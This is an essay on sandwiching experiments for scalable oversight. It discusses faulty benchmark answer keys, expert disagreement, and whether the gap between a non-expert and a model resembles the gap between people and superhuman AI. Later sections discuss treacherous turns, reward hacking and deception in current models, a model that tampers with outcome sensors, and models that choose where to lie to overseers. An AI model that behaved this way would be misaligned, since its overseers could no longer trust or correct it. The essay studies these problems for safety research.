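A full test could use tax advice. Researchers would train three copies of the same model, one on laypeople's unaided ratings, one on ratings laypeople made with the help of critiques or debate, and one on tax advisers' ratings. Other tax advisers would then grade answers from all three without knowing which copy wrote them. If the copies scored 60, 72 and 80 out of 100, the critiques or debate would have closed 60% of the gap between the first copy and the third (12 of 20 points).

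The comparison should also include the original model, because training on unaided ratings can make a model worse. If the original model scored 70 before training, the protocol has gained only 2 of the 10 points that expert supervision would have gained. The laypeople should also judge new answers from the trained model, since these may be harder for them to judge.

In such a test, each copy needs its own set of ratings and its own training run. McAleese and colleagues considered this kind of comparison the ideal test of critiques but found it too expensive, so they counted the bugs that reviewers caught instead.

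## What if the experts are wrong, or the model overtakes them?

In a sandwiching experiment, the experts' score sets the upper end of the gap that overseers try to close, and their answers serve as the answer key. If the experts make mistakes, the upper end is in the wrong place and some correct answers are marked wrong.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. An expert may misread a question or enter the wrong letter, and these errors are more or less random. Where experts disagree, the answer key records the opinion of whoever wrote it. A whole field may also believe something false, and then a second expert would only confirm the error. Finally, an answer may be out of date, like a tax answer that uses last year's thresholds.

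### How a faulty key changes the scores

Random slips make every difference look smaller. Suppose each question has two options and the key is wrong on a random share $e$ of them. Someone whose true accuracy is $p$ gets a point for a right answer where the key is right, and for a wrong answer where the key is wrong. Their measured accuracy is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)\,e.$$

Differences between scores are therefore multiplied by $1-2e$. If 5% of the key is wrong, true scores of 97% and 90% appear as 92.3% and 86%, so a 7-point lead becomes 6.3 points. With four options, the differences shrink less, by a factor of $1-\tfrac{4}{3}e$, because a wrong answer matches a wrong key only a third of the time.

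Random errors in the answer key don't change the share of the gap recovered if researchers score everyone, including the experts, with the same key, but they do if the expert score comes from somewhere else. For example, if the true scores are 70% for the model, 80% for the person with the model and 90% for experts, the share is 50%. Suppose the faulty key lowers the first two scores to 68% and 77%. If the researchers compare these with a published expert score of 90%, the share drops to 9/22, or 41%.

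Errors that experts share can do much more damage. Suppose the experts are wrong about the same 10 of 100 two-option medical questions, because a treatment they all learned about doesn't work. The model has been trained on newer studies and gets those 10 right, along with 80 of the other 90. A layperson checks the model's answers against a standard textbook that contains the experts' mistake, and so overrules the model on all 10. The layperson also corrects 4 of the model's real errors.

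| | Really right | Right according to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 80 |
| Person with model | 84 | 94 |

The oversight made the answers 6 points worse, but the experiment would measure a 14-point gain. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### What audits of answer keys found

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 100 questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the questions contain an error, though in virology 57% do. If these errors were all random wrong answer keys, the measured lead of nearly 10 points over the model in the 2022 chat experiment would correspond to a true lead of nearly 11. Random errors at this rate don't threaten that result, but shared errors could.

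Current models' scores on GPQA Diamond indirectly limit how many answers in its key can be wrong. A model that scores 96.3% disagrees with the key on about 7 of the 198 questions, so at most about 7 answers can be wrong, not counting any where the model makes the same mistake as the key. A partial check of the same questions is consistent with this limit. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) includes correct and flawed solutions to them, and experts marked 382 of the 396 samples as reliable.

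The worst figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions written by experts. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation, used human reviewers and AI to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions against the published literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. The exam's makers reportedly put expert disagreement at about 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, which is still high for an answer key.

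The way the makers chose the questions probably contributed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes only questions that leading models failed. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and a model can solve 80% of the questions. The model fails 190 of the 950 sound questions. It also appears to fail nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because it passes only by making the same mistake as the expert. Faulty questions then make up about a fifth of those kept, up from a twentieth. Any experiment that selects questions because a model got them wrong has this problem, including sandwiching experiments, which need such questions.

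Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited the exam's physics questions and five other physics benchmarks. On 98 of 202 questions, every attempt by the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Physicists reviewed those 98 and found that the question or its reference answer was at fault in 86, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model had made a mistake in only 8. If a sandwiching experiment had used these questions, an overseer who rejected all 98 answers would have received a perfect score.

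Many of the flawed questions in the audit had no single right answer. One, on calculating the energy of a magnetic system, did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four.

The audit also changed the ranking of three models on a benchmark called PHYBench. GPT-5.6-Sol came last with 26.5% before the corrections and first with 90.2% after them, although by then the flawed questions had been removed and all three models were within 3 points of each other. Most of the faults were in an automatic grader. For example, it gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same number.

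### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished problems from current research, each with an answer that is easy to verify and hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50 problems.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They took these answers to the experts who had contributed the problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every case. An expert who fixes a faulty step and arrives at a number that nobody could guess has very probably found the right answer, even if the model's answer prompted the expert to look for the error.

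Checking only the disagreements, however, still biases the model's score upward. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and the model makes the same mistake on 4 of them and is right on the other 6. It also correctly answers 80 of the 90 questions where the key is right. The model matches the key 84 times, so experts review the 16 disagreements and correct the key's 6 errors among them. The model now scores 90, but only 86 of its answers are right, because nobody reviewed the 4 questions where the model and the key made the same mistake.

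The physicists' audit has the same limitation, because on four of the six benchmarks it covered only questions the model appeared to fail. In *TheoPhysEval*, some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Researchers could estimate how many shared errors remain by also reviewing a random sample of the answers where the model and the key agree.

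### When the experts disagree

The physics problems have definite answers, so experts who look again can usually settle who was right. Many judgements people would want to make about advanced AI are less clear-cut. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reports how far AI safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by a Claude model. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had scored one at least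 2 points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best AI model.

Recordings of the discussions suggest that better procedures could prevent some of the disagreements. Misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work caused 32% of them. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalise, or from different views on what makes a proposal valuable, and careful reading doesn't remove those differences.

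An agreement of 77% limits what any overseer can be shown to achieve. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77,$$

which gives a $q$ of about 87%. A perfect overseer would then match the labels only 87% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time would score about 72%. Someone who matched the labels 95% of the time would have become good at predicting these particular researchers, mistakes included.

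These figures are rough. The estimate of 77% comes from 85 pairs, which gives it a standard error of at least 4.6 points. The labels come from confident researchers and may be better than the scores used to check them. But researchers in the same field may agree because they share a mistaken view, in which case their labels are less accurate than the calculation suggests.

Agreement was even lower in an astronomy pilot for *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), where human readers classified the outcomes of research questions and chose the same label less than half the time. Their kappa was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other but agreed far less with the human readers. The models' agreement may only reflect similar training, so it doesn't establish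 that their labels are a reliable answer key.

### What better ground truth costs

The usual remedy is to have several experts answer independently before someone adjudicates. This works well for catching careless mistakes, and it exposes disagreements that a single expert's answers would hide. It also takes a lot of time. By the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, their ten researchers spent about 90 hours in total on scoring and discussion to get 92 usable comparisons. Keeping only the cases where experts are confident makes the labels more reliable but removes the hardest judgements, which may be where oversight is most needed.

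Adding more experts doesn't correct errors they all share. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests models on 82 unsolved research questions, makes this point about its own evaluators, whose agreement doesn't show how often they accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. The paper suggests supporting a result with formal proofs, programs that construct the claimed object, or repeated calculations.

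**Formal proofs and tests** can settle questions that no expert can answer. Chandra and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that an AI system solved in September 2026. OpenAI published a formal proof along with the solution, so a computer can check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Software tests give weaker assurance, because a wrong program can pass all of them. Neither method is much use for judging medical advice or a research plan.

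Researchers can also plant errors in a piece of work, or have experts annotate the errors already in it, so that they know where the flaws are. *FindTheFlaws* provides such material in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban. The main advantage is that researchers can tell whether an overseer rejected a solution for the right reason. With an ordinary answer key, an overseer who rejects a wrong diagnosis because of an imaginary dosage problem gets full credit.

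GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling right solutions to the GPQA questions from flawed ones, but worse than them at identifying the flaw. In the hardest set, arguments about computer programs reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the annotated fault in these arguments 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the human expert baseline. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these cases are ambiguous.

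Annotation therefore still depends on fallible experts. Experts marked only 222 of the 319 medical samples as reliable. On the GPQA questions, a model given both the correct solution and the flawed one picked out the same first error as the human author only 78.5% of the time. Planted errors may also differ from the ones a deceptive model would make, so success on planted errors may not carry over, as with the detector that Wen and colleagues tried.

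**Partitioned supervision** is meant for questions that no single expert can answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask each expert only about their own field. Suppose a case has four possible diagnoses, each from a different medical speciality. The researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the diagnosis in that field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the full answer. Otherwise they have ruled out one option, and many such answers together are enough to estimate a model's accuracy.

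If a model's answer is wrong, it is one of the three wrong options, and there is a 1 in 3 chance that it is the one the specialist ruled out. A model that picks the ruled-out option in 5% of cases is therefore wrong in about 15%. In general, if there are $K$ options and the model avoids the ruled-out one in a share $q$ of cases, its estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

With $K = 4$ and $q = 95\%$, this gives 85%. The estimate is less precise, so the researchers need $1 + (K-2)/A$ ruled-out options to replace each full answer, where $A$ is the model's true accuracy. At 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 ruled-out options when each question has four options and 10.4 when it has ten.

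Researchers could use this method to compare a model alone with a layperson using the model, even if no doctor could answer all the questions. But the method assumes that specialists are right about their own fields, and it magnifies their mistakes. With four options, mistakes that lower $q$ by 1 point lower the estimated accuracy by 3 points. The method also doesn't show which of the model's answers are correct, and it needs questions whose options divide neatly between fields.

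### When the model outperforms the available experts

Once a model scores higher than the experts, as on GPQA, the share of the gap recovered is no longer meaningful. But if researchers can grade answers reliably, they can still test whether a person with the model does better than the model alone, and whether the person catches its errors without rejecting too many of its right answers.

Researchers then have to grade answers against something more reliable than an expert's first attempt. In mathematics, they could use a proof checker. They might give overseers ordinary-language versions of computer-checked proofs, along with altered versions in which one step fails, and test which oversight protocol best helps people tell the valid proofs from the altered ones. Even professional mathematicians could be the non-experts in such an experiment. However, people could use the checker itself on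 tasks that have one, and the result would provide little evidence about tasks that don't.

Experts can also remain useful as adjudicators, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* found their own mistakes once they had a reason to look. But an expert who reviews a stronger model's work oversees it much as the laypeople in the experiment do. After the model has been right several times, the expert may assume it is right again, and this confirmation bias could enter the ground truth. Adjudicators who compare two solutions without knowing which one the model wrote are less exposed to this bias, though blinding doesn't help if they can't judge either solution.

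Tasks on which experts still lead have their own difficulties. Current models have overtaken or nearly matched experts on many questions with settled answers, such as well-posed physics calculations. On judging research proposals, researchers' estimated accuracy of 77% is still well above the best model's 60%, which suits a sandwiching experiment. But the labels for that task are probably wrong often enough to shrink every measured difference by about a quarter. If an oversight protocol truly raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, the experiment would show a gain of about 7 points. With 92 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment could easily fail to detect the improvement.

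## Does the gap between a non-expert and a model resemble the gap between people and a superhuman system?

Suppose that laypeople using some protocol supervised a medical model as well as doctors could. To conclude that the protocol would also work on a system that surpasses every doctor, one needs an argument by analogy:

1. The protocol lets non-experts match experts at overseeing a model.
2. The obstacle those non-experts overcame is of the same kind as the one humanity would face with a superhuman system.
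3. So the protocol should help humanity too.

No sandwiching experiment with human overseers has fully succeeded. Even a complete success would help little with the long-term problem of overseeing superhuman systems if the gap between people and those systems is different from the gap between a non-expert and a current model. People have argued about whether the two gaps are different since Cotra first circulated her proposal.

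Cotra expected aids that work across domains and skill levels to keep working just beyond the level of the best humans. This is plausible for a model only slightly better than those humans, but the aids' success across domains and skill levels is much weaker evidence that they would work with a far better system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, commented on her draft that such reasoning must be "hedged around very carefully". He listed conditions that might hold in the experiment but fail later. The experimental model may be too weak to represent human psychology in detail. The researchers may have optimised it only lightly. It may also have faced the same kind of situation in testing as in training, whereas a powerful system would change the world it operates in. He wanted researchers to state such conditions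 whenever they report a success.

The same oversight protocol can work on one model and fail on a more capable one. For example, overseers who ask the same medical question in many wordings can catch a model that makes up its answers as it goes along. But a model that could predict those wordings could prepare one false answer that fits them all.

### Knowledge that no person has

A layperson who oversees a medical model lacks knowledge that other people have, and could eventually learn it from textbooks. Even this kind of gap is hard to close. The alignment researcher John Wentworth compared it to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two together. People have faced this problem for centuries without solving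 it well. He gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve sandwiching in a way that carries over between domains without major conceptual progress, though he also called it the most promising part of Cotra's proposal.

Cotra thought it was too early to say whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard, because few people had worked on it. Another commenter pointed out that the business owner could study the relevant law for a year. That is impractical for most contracts, but some proposals for AI oversight try to get the same benefit by splitting a question among many people, or many copies of a model, who each think briefly. Wentworth objected that this works only if the question can be broken into small pieces, because nobody involved thinks for long.

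The year of study is possible because earlier lawyers turned their experience into concepts they could teach. Some of what a superhuman system knows may not have been put into teachable concepts. One commenter imagined a small neural network, with 5,000 parameters, that uses 15 facts about a patient to predict how badly they will react to a drug. A language model might learn a pattern like this from thousands of online posts about side effects, even though medical science has no theory of it. If an overseer asked why the drug was dangerous for one patient, the full answer would be the 5,000 parameters. Any shorter explanation would leave something out, and the overseer could not tell whether the missing part mattered.

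Chat and debate would be of limited use here because both work by giving people facts and reasons they can understand. This is probably the most serious difference between the two gaps.

One reply is that people can check some claims without understanding them. Doctors could record the formula's predictions for a thousand patients and see who falls ill. Cotra suggested a similar test for a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers would train one copy on feedback from analysts who have AI assistance and another on how the stocks performed over a year. If the two copies did about equally well, the assisted feedback would have drawn out most of the model's ability. But this only works where outcomes arrive soon and mistakes do little harm. Cotra also warned that a much more capable system might tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure outcomes.

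Researchers could also test the claim directly in a domain where machines already know things that no person does. Cotra set Go aside because its rules provide a perfect training signal, but that signal would also make a good answer key. The experiment might go as follows:

- Researchers collect pairs of moves where a strong Go program has established which is better. In half of the pairs, professionals can tell which it is. In the other half, they do no better than chance.
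- Amateurs judge the pairs that professionals understand, with and without a protocol such as debate between two copies of the program.
- Professionals judge the pairs that they don't understand, again with and without the protocol.

If the protocol helped the amateurs but not the professionals, it would work only where some person already had the missing knowledge. If it helped both groups about equally, that would support the analogy in a way that no medical or legal experiment can. A game is a narrow test, though, because a Go position contains everything relevant to choosing a move, which isn't true of most real decisions.

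Yudkowsky and his colleague Evan Hubinger doubted that overseers should rely so much on what a model says, and both wanted research into what happens inside it. Hubinger wanted a model that tells people everything it knows, and he worried that researchers on a medical advice project would spend their time on medical details that teach them little about alignment. Cotra replied that a project simply about honesty would attract work on lies that people can already spot. Hubinger thought this was a good point and came to view her approach more favourably, though he still feared "a lot of useless product engineering".

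### One gap and the slope beyond it

Even if the two gaps are of the same kind, they may be of very different sizes. A success with law students and one model covers only one size of gap. The rated games of Engels and colleagues suggest that oversight gets harder as the gap widens, and the chess results of Burns and colleagues suggest the same about training on weak labels.

Cotra's original plan asked researchers to show, by argument or experiment, that people would not need to do much more work if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer.

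A suitable experiment would test several models and overseers with different levels of expertise on one task. For tax law, the overseers might be people with no legal training, law students and practising lawyers. People and models would all answer the same questions, and researchers would rate them on one scale using a chess-style rating system that treats each question as an opponent. The overseers would then judge other answers from the models, half of them wrong, so that random guessing would score 50% on average.

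Suppose overseers score 92%, 89% and 86% when the model's rating is 100, 200 and 300 points above theirs. (These numbers are invented.) A straight line fits them exactly:

$$a = 95 - 0.03\,d,$$

where $a$ is the percentage of correct judgments and $d$ is the gap in points. But perhaps overseers can follow a model's explanations fairly well up to some point and then quickly lose track. A curve with that shape is

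$$a = 50 + \frac{45}{1 + e^{(d-500)/150}}.$$

| Gap | Measured | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 200 | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| 300 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 500 | not measured | 80% | 73% |
| 800 | not measured | 71% | 55% |

With 300 judgments at each gap, the standard errors are nearly 2 percentage points, so the results fit both equations. At a gap of 800 points, the straight line predicts useful oversight, while the curve predicts oversight little better than chance. Someone who saw only the first three rows might confidently choose the wrong equation.

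More judgments at small gaps would hardly help distinguish the two predictions. At a gap of 200, they differ by 0.6 points, which would take more than 10,000 judgments to detect. At a gap of 500, they differ by about 7 points, and 300 judgments would probably be enough. Researchers should therefore spend their money on the widest gap at which experts can still grade the model, even if overseers do badly there. Some extrapolation will still be needed if the gap between humanity and a superhuman system is wider than that, as it may be.

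The same experiment could show whether the size of the gap is the right thing to measure. A law student with a mid-sized model and a practising lawyer with a large one might both face a gap of 200 points. If the students were right 89% of the time and the lawyers 80%, oversight would be harder at higher levels of ability even with the same gap. A slope measured on beginners would be too optimistic for the people who oversee a superhuman system, since they will be at the top of the human range. If the two groups scored about the same, the slope would be better evidence about those overseers.

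Cotra suggested another comparison for models that already outperform everyone. Top analysts and ordinary people would each train a stock-picking model with the same AI assistance. If the assistance makes up for differences in expertise, the two groups' models should behave alike. The comparison is attractive because it needs no answer key, but the models could also behave alike because the assistance misled both groups in the same way.

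More than the size of the gap will change. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate and is now chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, gave an example from Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a reasonably strong amateur, noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weaker players.

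A human overseer's ability also stays roughly fixed while a model trains against it. An experiment with a static model measures how well the overseer does before the model has learned the overseer's weaknesses, and the training experiments described earlier suggest that this learning can make a large difference. Researchers would therefore need to measure the slope after different amounts of training as well as at several gap sizes. Yudkowsky's warning about light optimisation is another reason to do this.

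### A model that is trying to deceive

Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, raised the objection that it may be poor preparation for a *treacherous turn*, in which a model acts helpfully during training because it knows it is being trained, then causes harm once it can succeed. Such a model has a stake in what its overseers believe, unlike one that repeats bad medical advice from internet forums.

She acknowledged this weakness and said she didn't know how relevant sandwiching would be to the problem. But she argued that other practical research did no better. Only some theoretical work aimed directly at treachery, and nobody knew whether it would succeed. She also thought much of the danger came from more ordinary failures, such as training a model on the wrong objective, which sandwiching is well suited to study.

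Her main hope was that milder forms of treachery would appear first, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe. Researchers who had practised on models that outperform their overseers would then be well placed to notice these forms, look for more and work out what to do. Another commenter argued that models would give useful advice in narrow fields well before they could plan a betrayal. On that view, researchers should do this work soon, while it is still safe.

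Some of the milder forms have since appeared. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving refers to reward hacking and deception in current models as established facts. He isn't reassured that the harm has been small, because the models may lack the ability to do more. If a model cheats when it can gain a little, he sees no strong reason to expect it to behave well when it could gain a lot. Researchers now have examples to study, as Cotra hoped, but only those that somebody noticed, and these don't show how a more capable model would behave.

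Hubinger thought that people have already lost once a model is actively trying to fool the tools they use to inspect it. He wanted to use those tools earlier, to understand training well enough that such a model never develops. Yudkowsky expected some view of a model's internal reasoning to at least provide "a couple of warning lights" until the model could hide its thoughts. If either is right, a protocol that relies only on a model's answers would not be enough.

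Experimenters can make the two gaps more alike by telling models to mislead. Debate already does this by assigning one side a false answer, but the experimenters choose the questions, whereas a model that was really trying to deceive would choose what to lie about. Suppose that overseers of a medical model catch 90% of false claims about doses, which they can look up, and 10% of false claims about diagnoses. If the experimenters spread the lies evenly over the two subjects, the overseers catch half of them. A model that knew the overseers' weak spot would lie only about diagnoses, and they would miss 90% of its lies.

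A more demanding test would let the model choose when to lie. After seeing which lies the overseers caught in an earlier round, it might answer 200 questions with instructions to mislead on any 10 of them. The difference between the catch rates for assigned and chosen lies would show how much the usual design overstates the overseers' ability to catch lies. Such a model would still be following instructions, and training for honesty may have made it bad at lying. Researchers could instead reward a weak, well-contained model for every lie that goes unnoticed. That would come closer to the feared case of a model that aims to deceive its overseers, although it would not show whether a model might develop that aim by itself.

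### Methods chosen with the answers in view

The researchers chose their method because it scored well with the experts, even if the overseers never see the experts' grades. Yudkowsky thought the experts were a useful check only as long as researchers "don't try too many times".

Testing many versions of a protocol can make a useless one look effective. If a team tries 20 versions, none of which helps, and measures each with a standard error of 5 points, the best will appear to help by about 9 points on average, through luck alone. That is nearly as large as the lead over the model in the 2022 chat experiment, although that experiment tested only one method.

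Testing the winning version on fresh questions removes this error, but the team may also have fitted the method to the subject. After several rounds on medicine, the team might instruct overseers to ask about drug interactions because the model often omitted them. That instruction would help with new medical questions but not with bridge design.

Irving's experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind language model from about 2022, shows how poorly success on one task can carry over to another. His team had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. The team could see the failure and correct it. This example concerns a model's behaviour rather than an oversight protocol, and later models generalise better, as Irving partly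 accepts. But people overseeing a superhuman system would have to handle this kind of surprise without an expert's grade.

To test whether a protocol works without such corrections, researchers should fix every part of it in advance, including the instructions, the time limit and when overseers stop. They should then apply it once, in a field the team did not use during development, and publish the result whatever it is. A separate group should choose the field, since the developers might pick one that suits their method.

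One success of this kind would be stronger evidence than many rounds of improvement on a familiar task, but it would not be enough. Even if a protocol succeeded in five new fields out of five, its true success rate could be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level (because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). All five fields would also have human experts who could grade the results.

One defence of the analogy is that the overseers of a real system would get some feedback. They could start with tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as predicting next week's electricity demand, and adjust their method as they saw the results. Cotra valued sandwiching partly for this reason. She thought it much safer to meet serious problems while models are weak and researchers have time to study them than in a hurry later. The objection still applies fully where a failure is irreversible, or where nobody would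 recognise it as a failure.

### Questions without an agreed standard

About 20 months after the proposal appeared, a reviewer more pessimistic than Cotra praised it as a step forward but doubted that it captured the hardest part of the problem. People broadly agree on how to judge medical advice and what terms to discuss it in, but they don't have that kind of agreement about what makes a future good, so no group of experts could supply the ground truth for that question.

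Another commenter thought sandwiching was the wrong design for moral questions, and gave a sharper example. Suppose the non-experts in an experiment mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support a right to it. A method that leads the non-experts to the experts' answer has replaced one group's values with another's, not corrected a mistake. If the same method then led the experts to a view the researchers found abhorrent, the researchers would surely reject the result rather than treat it as an improvement.

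Wentworth replied that such disputes matter little for safety. He argued that the values that determine whether advanced AI goes well are mostly ones so obvious that nobody thinks to mention them, such as not flooding a room to fill a pot with water. He thought an AI that wanted what one randomly chosen person wants would probably produce a reasonably good outcome. In his view, if a system's worst problem were a difficult moral dilemma, people would already have solved most of alignment.

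Wentworth himself worried that people approve of what looks good. Someone who asks an AI for a fusion power plant presumably also wants a design that nobody can easily turn into a bomb, but may not know enough to ask for that. If human approval is the only test, the AI can pass without addressing dangers its overseers haven't thought of. Wentworth therefore considered any project judged entirely by human feedback useless at best. He made an exception for sandwiching because the experts can expose work that merely looks good to the non-experts.

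Researchers can study unstated wishes without settling any moral dispute. For example, non-experts could request plans for a small theatre from a model instructed to leave out the fire exits unless somebody asks about them. Architects would then check whether the protocol had led the overseers to ask. The architects know which omissions to look for, but a superhuman system may pose dangers that no human expert would think of.

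Wentworth's reply is persuasive for the worst failures, but it doesn't cover everything people would want to oversee. A system that advises a health service might have to weigh drugs that prolong life by a few months against better care for premature babies. Experts can't mark one choice as correct, but they could check whether the overseers understood the consequences of each and leave the decision to the overseers. Such an experiment would measure whether people decide with accurate information, a more modest goal than measuring whether they decide well.

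### Views in 2026

Despite his criticisms, Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that "cautious relative optimism" described his attitude to Cotra's line of work, compared with most other alignment research. He was, and still is, much less hopeful about alignment as a whole. In a debate with Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, he said he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026). Irving held his hand high, which the two had agreed would signal strong disagreement.

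But Irving is not confident in present methods either. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects some kind of abrupt change as systems go from human level to well beyond it, and that all existing evidence comes from before that change. No current oversight method is certain to work at that level, even in a simplified mathematical model. He believes AI companies trust experiments on current models too much because experiments have worked so well in machine learning for decades.

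One of his examples is debate. People can argue for hours and exchange dozens or even hundreds of points, while current models lose accuracy after a few turns. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, but longer debates may have failed to help because the debaters could not sustain them. If so, the result is weak evidence about debates between much stronger systems.

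Paul Christiano, another co-author of the original debate proposal, expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, according to a summary of a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he thinks no single current approach has a better-than-even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution as progress accelerates.

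The gap between a non-expert and a model is a reasonable analogy for the gap between people and a superhuman system if that system is only slightly beyond the best experts, because it would still rely mostly on concepts that people have. The analogy gets weaker as the system's knowledge moves further from anything people know, as the gap grows beyond the range that experiments have measured, and as the system gets better at predicting its overseers.

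Irving's approach to experiments depends less on a general resemblance between the two gaps. He wants researchers to identify an obstacle they expect with superhuman systems and design a small experiment that reproduces it. The problem of obfuscated arguments shows that this can work. Barnes found it in debates between people about physics problems, and theorists later described it mathematically. A sandwiching experiment could reproduce it with false arguments too long for either debater to find the error. If a protocol failed on these arguments with present-day models, there would be little reason to expect it to handle longer ones from a stronger system.
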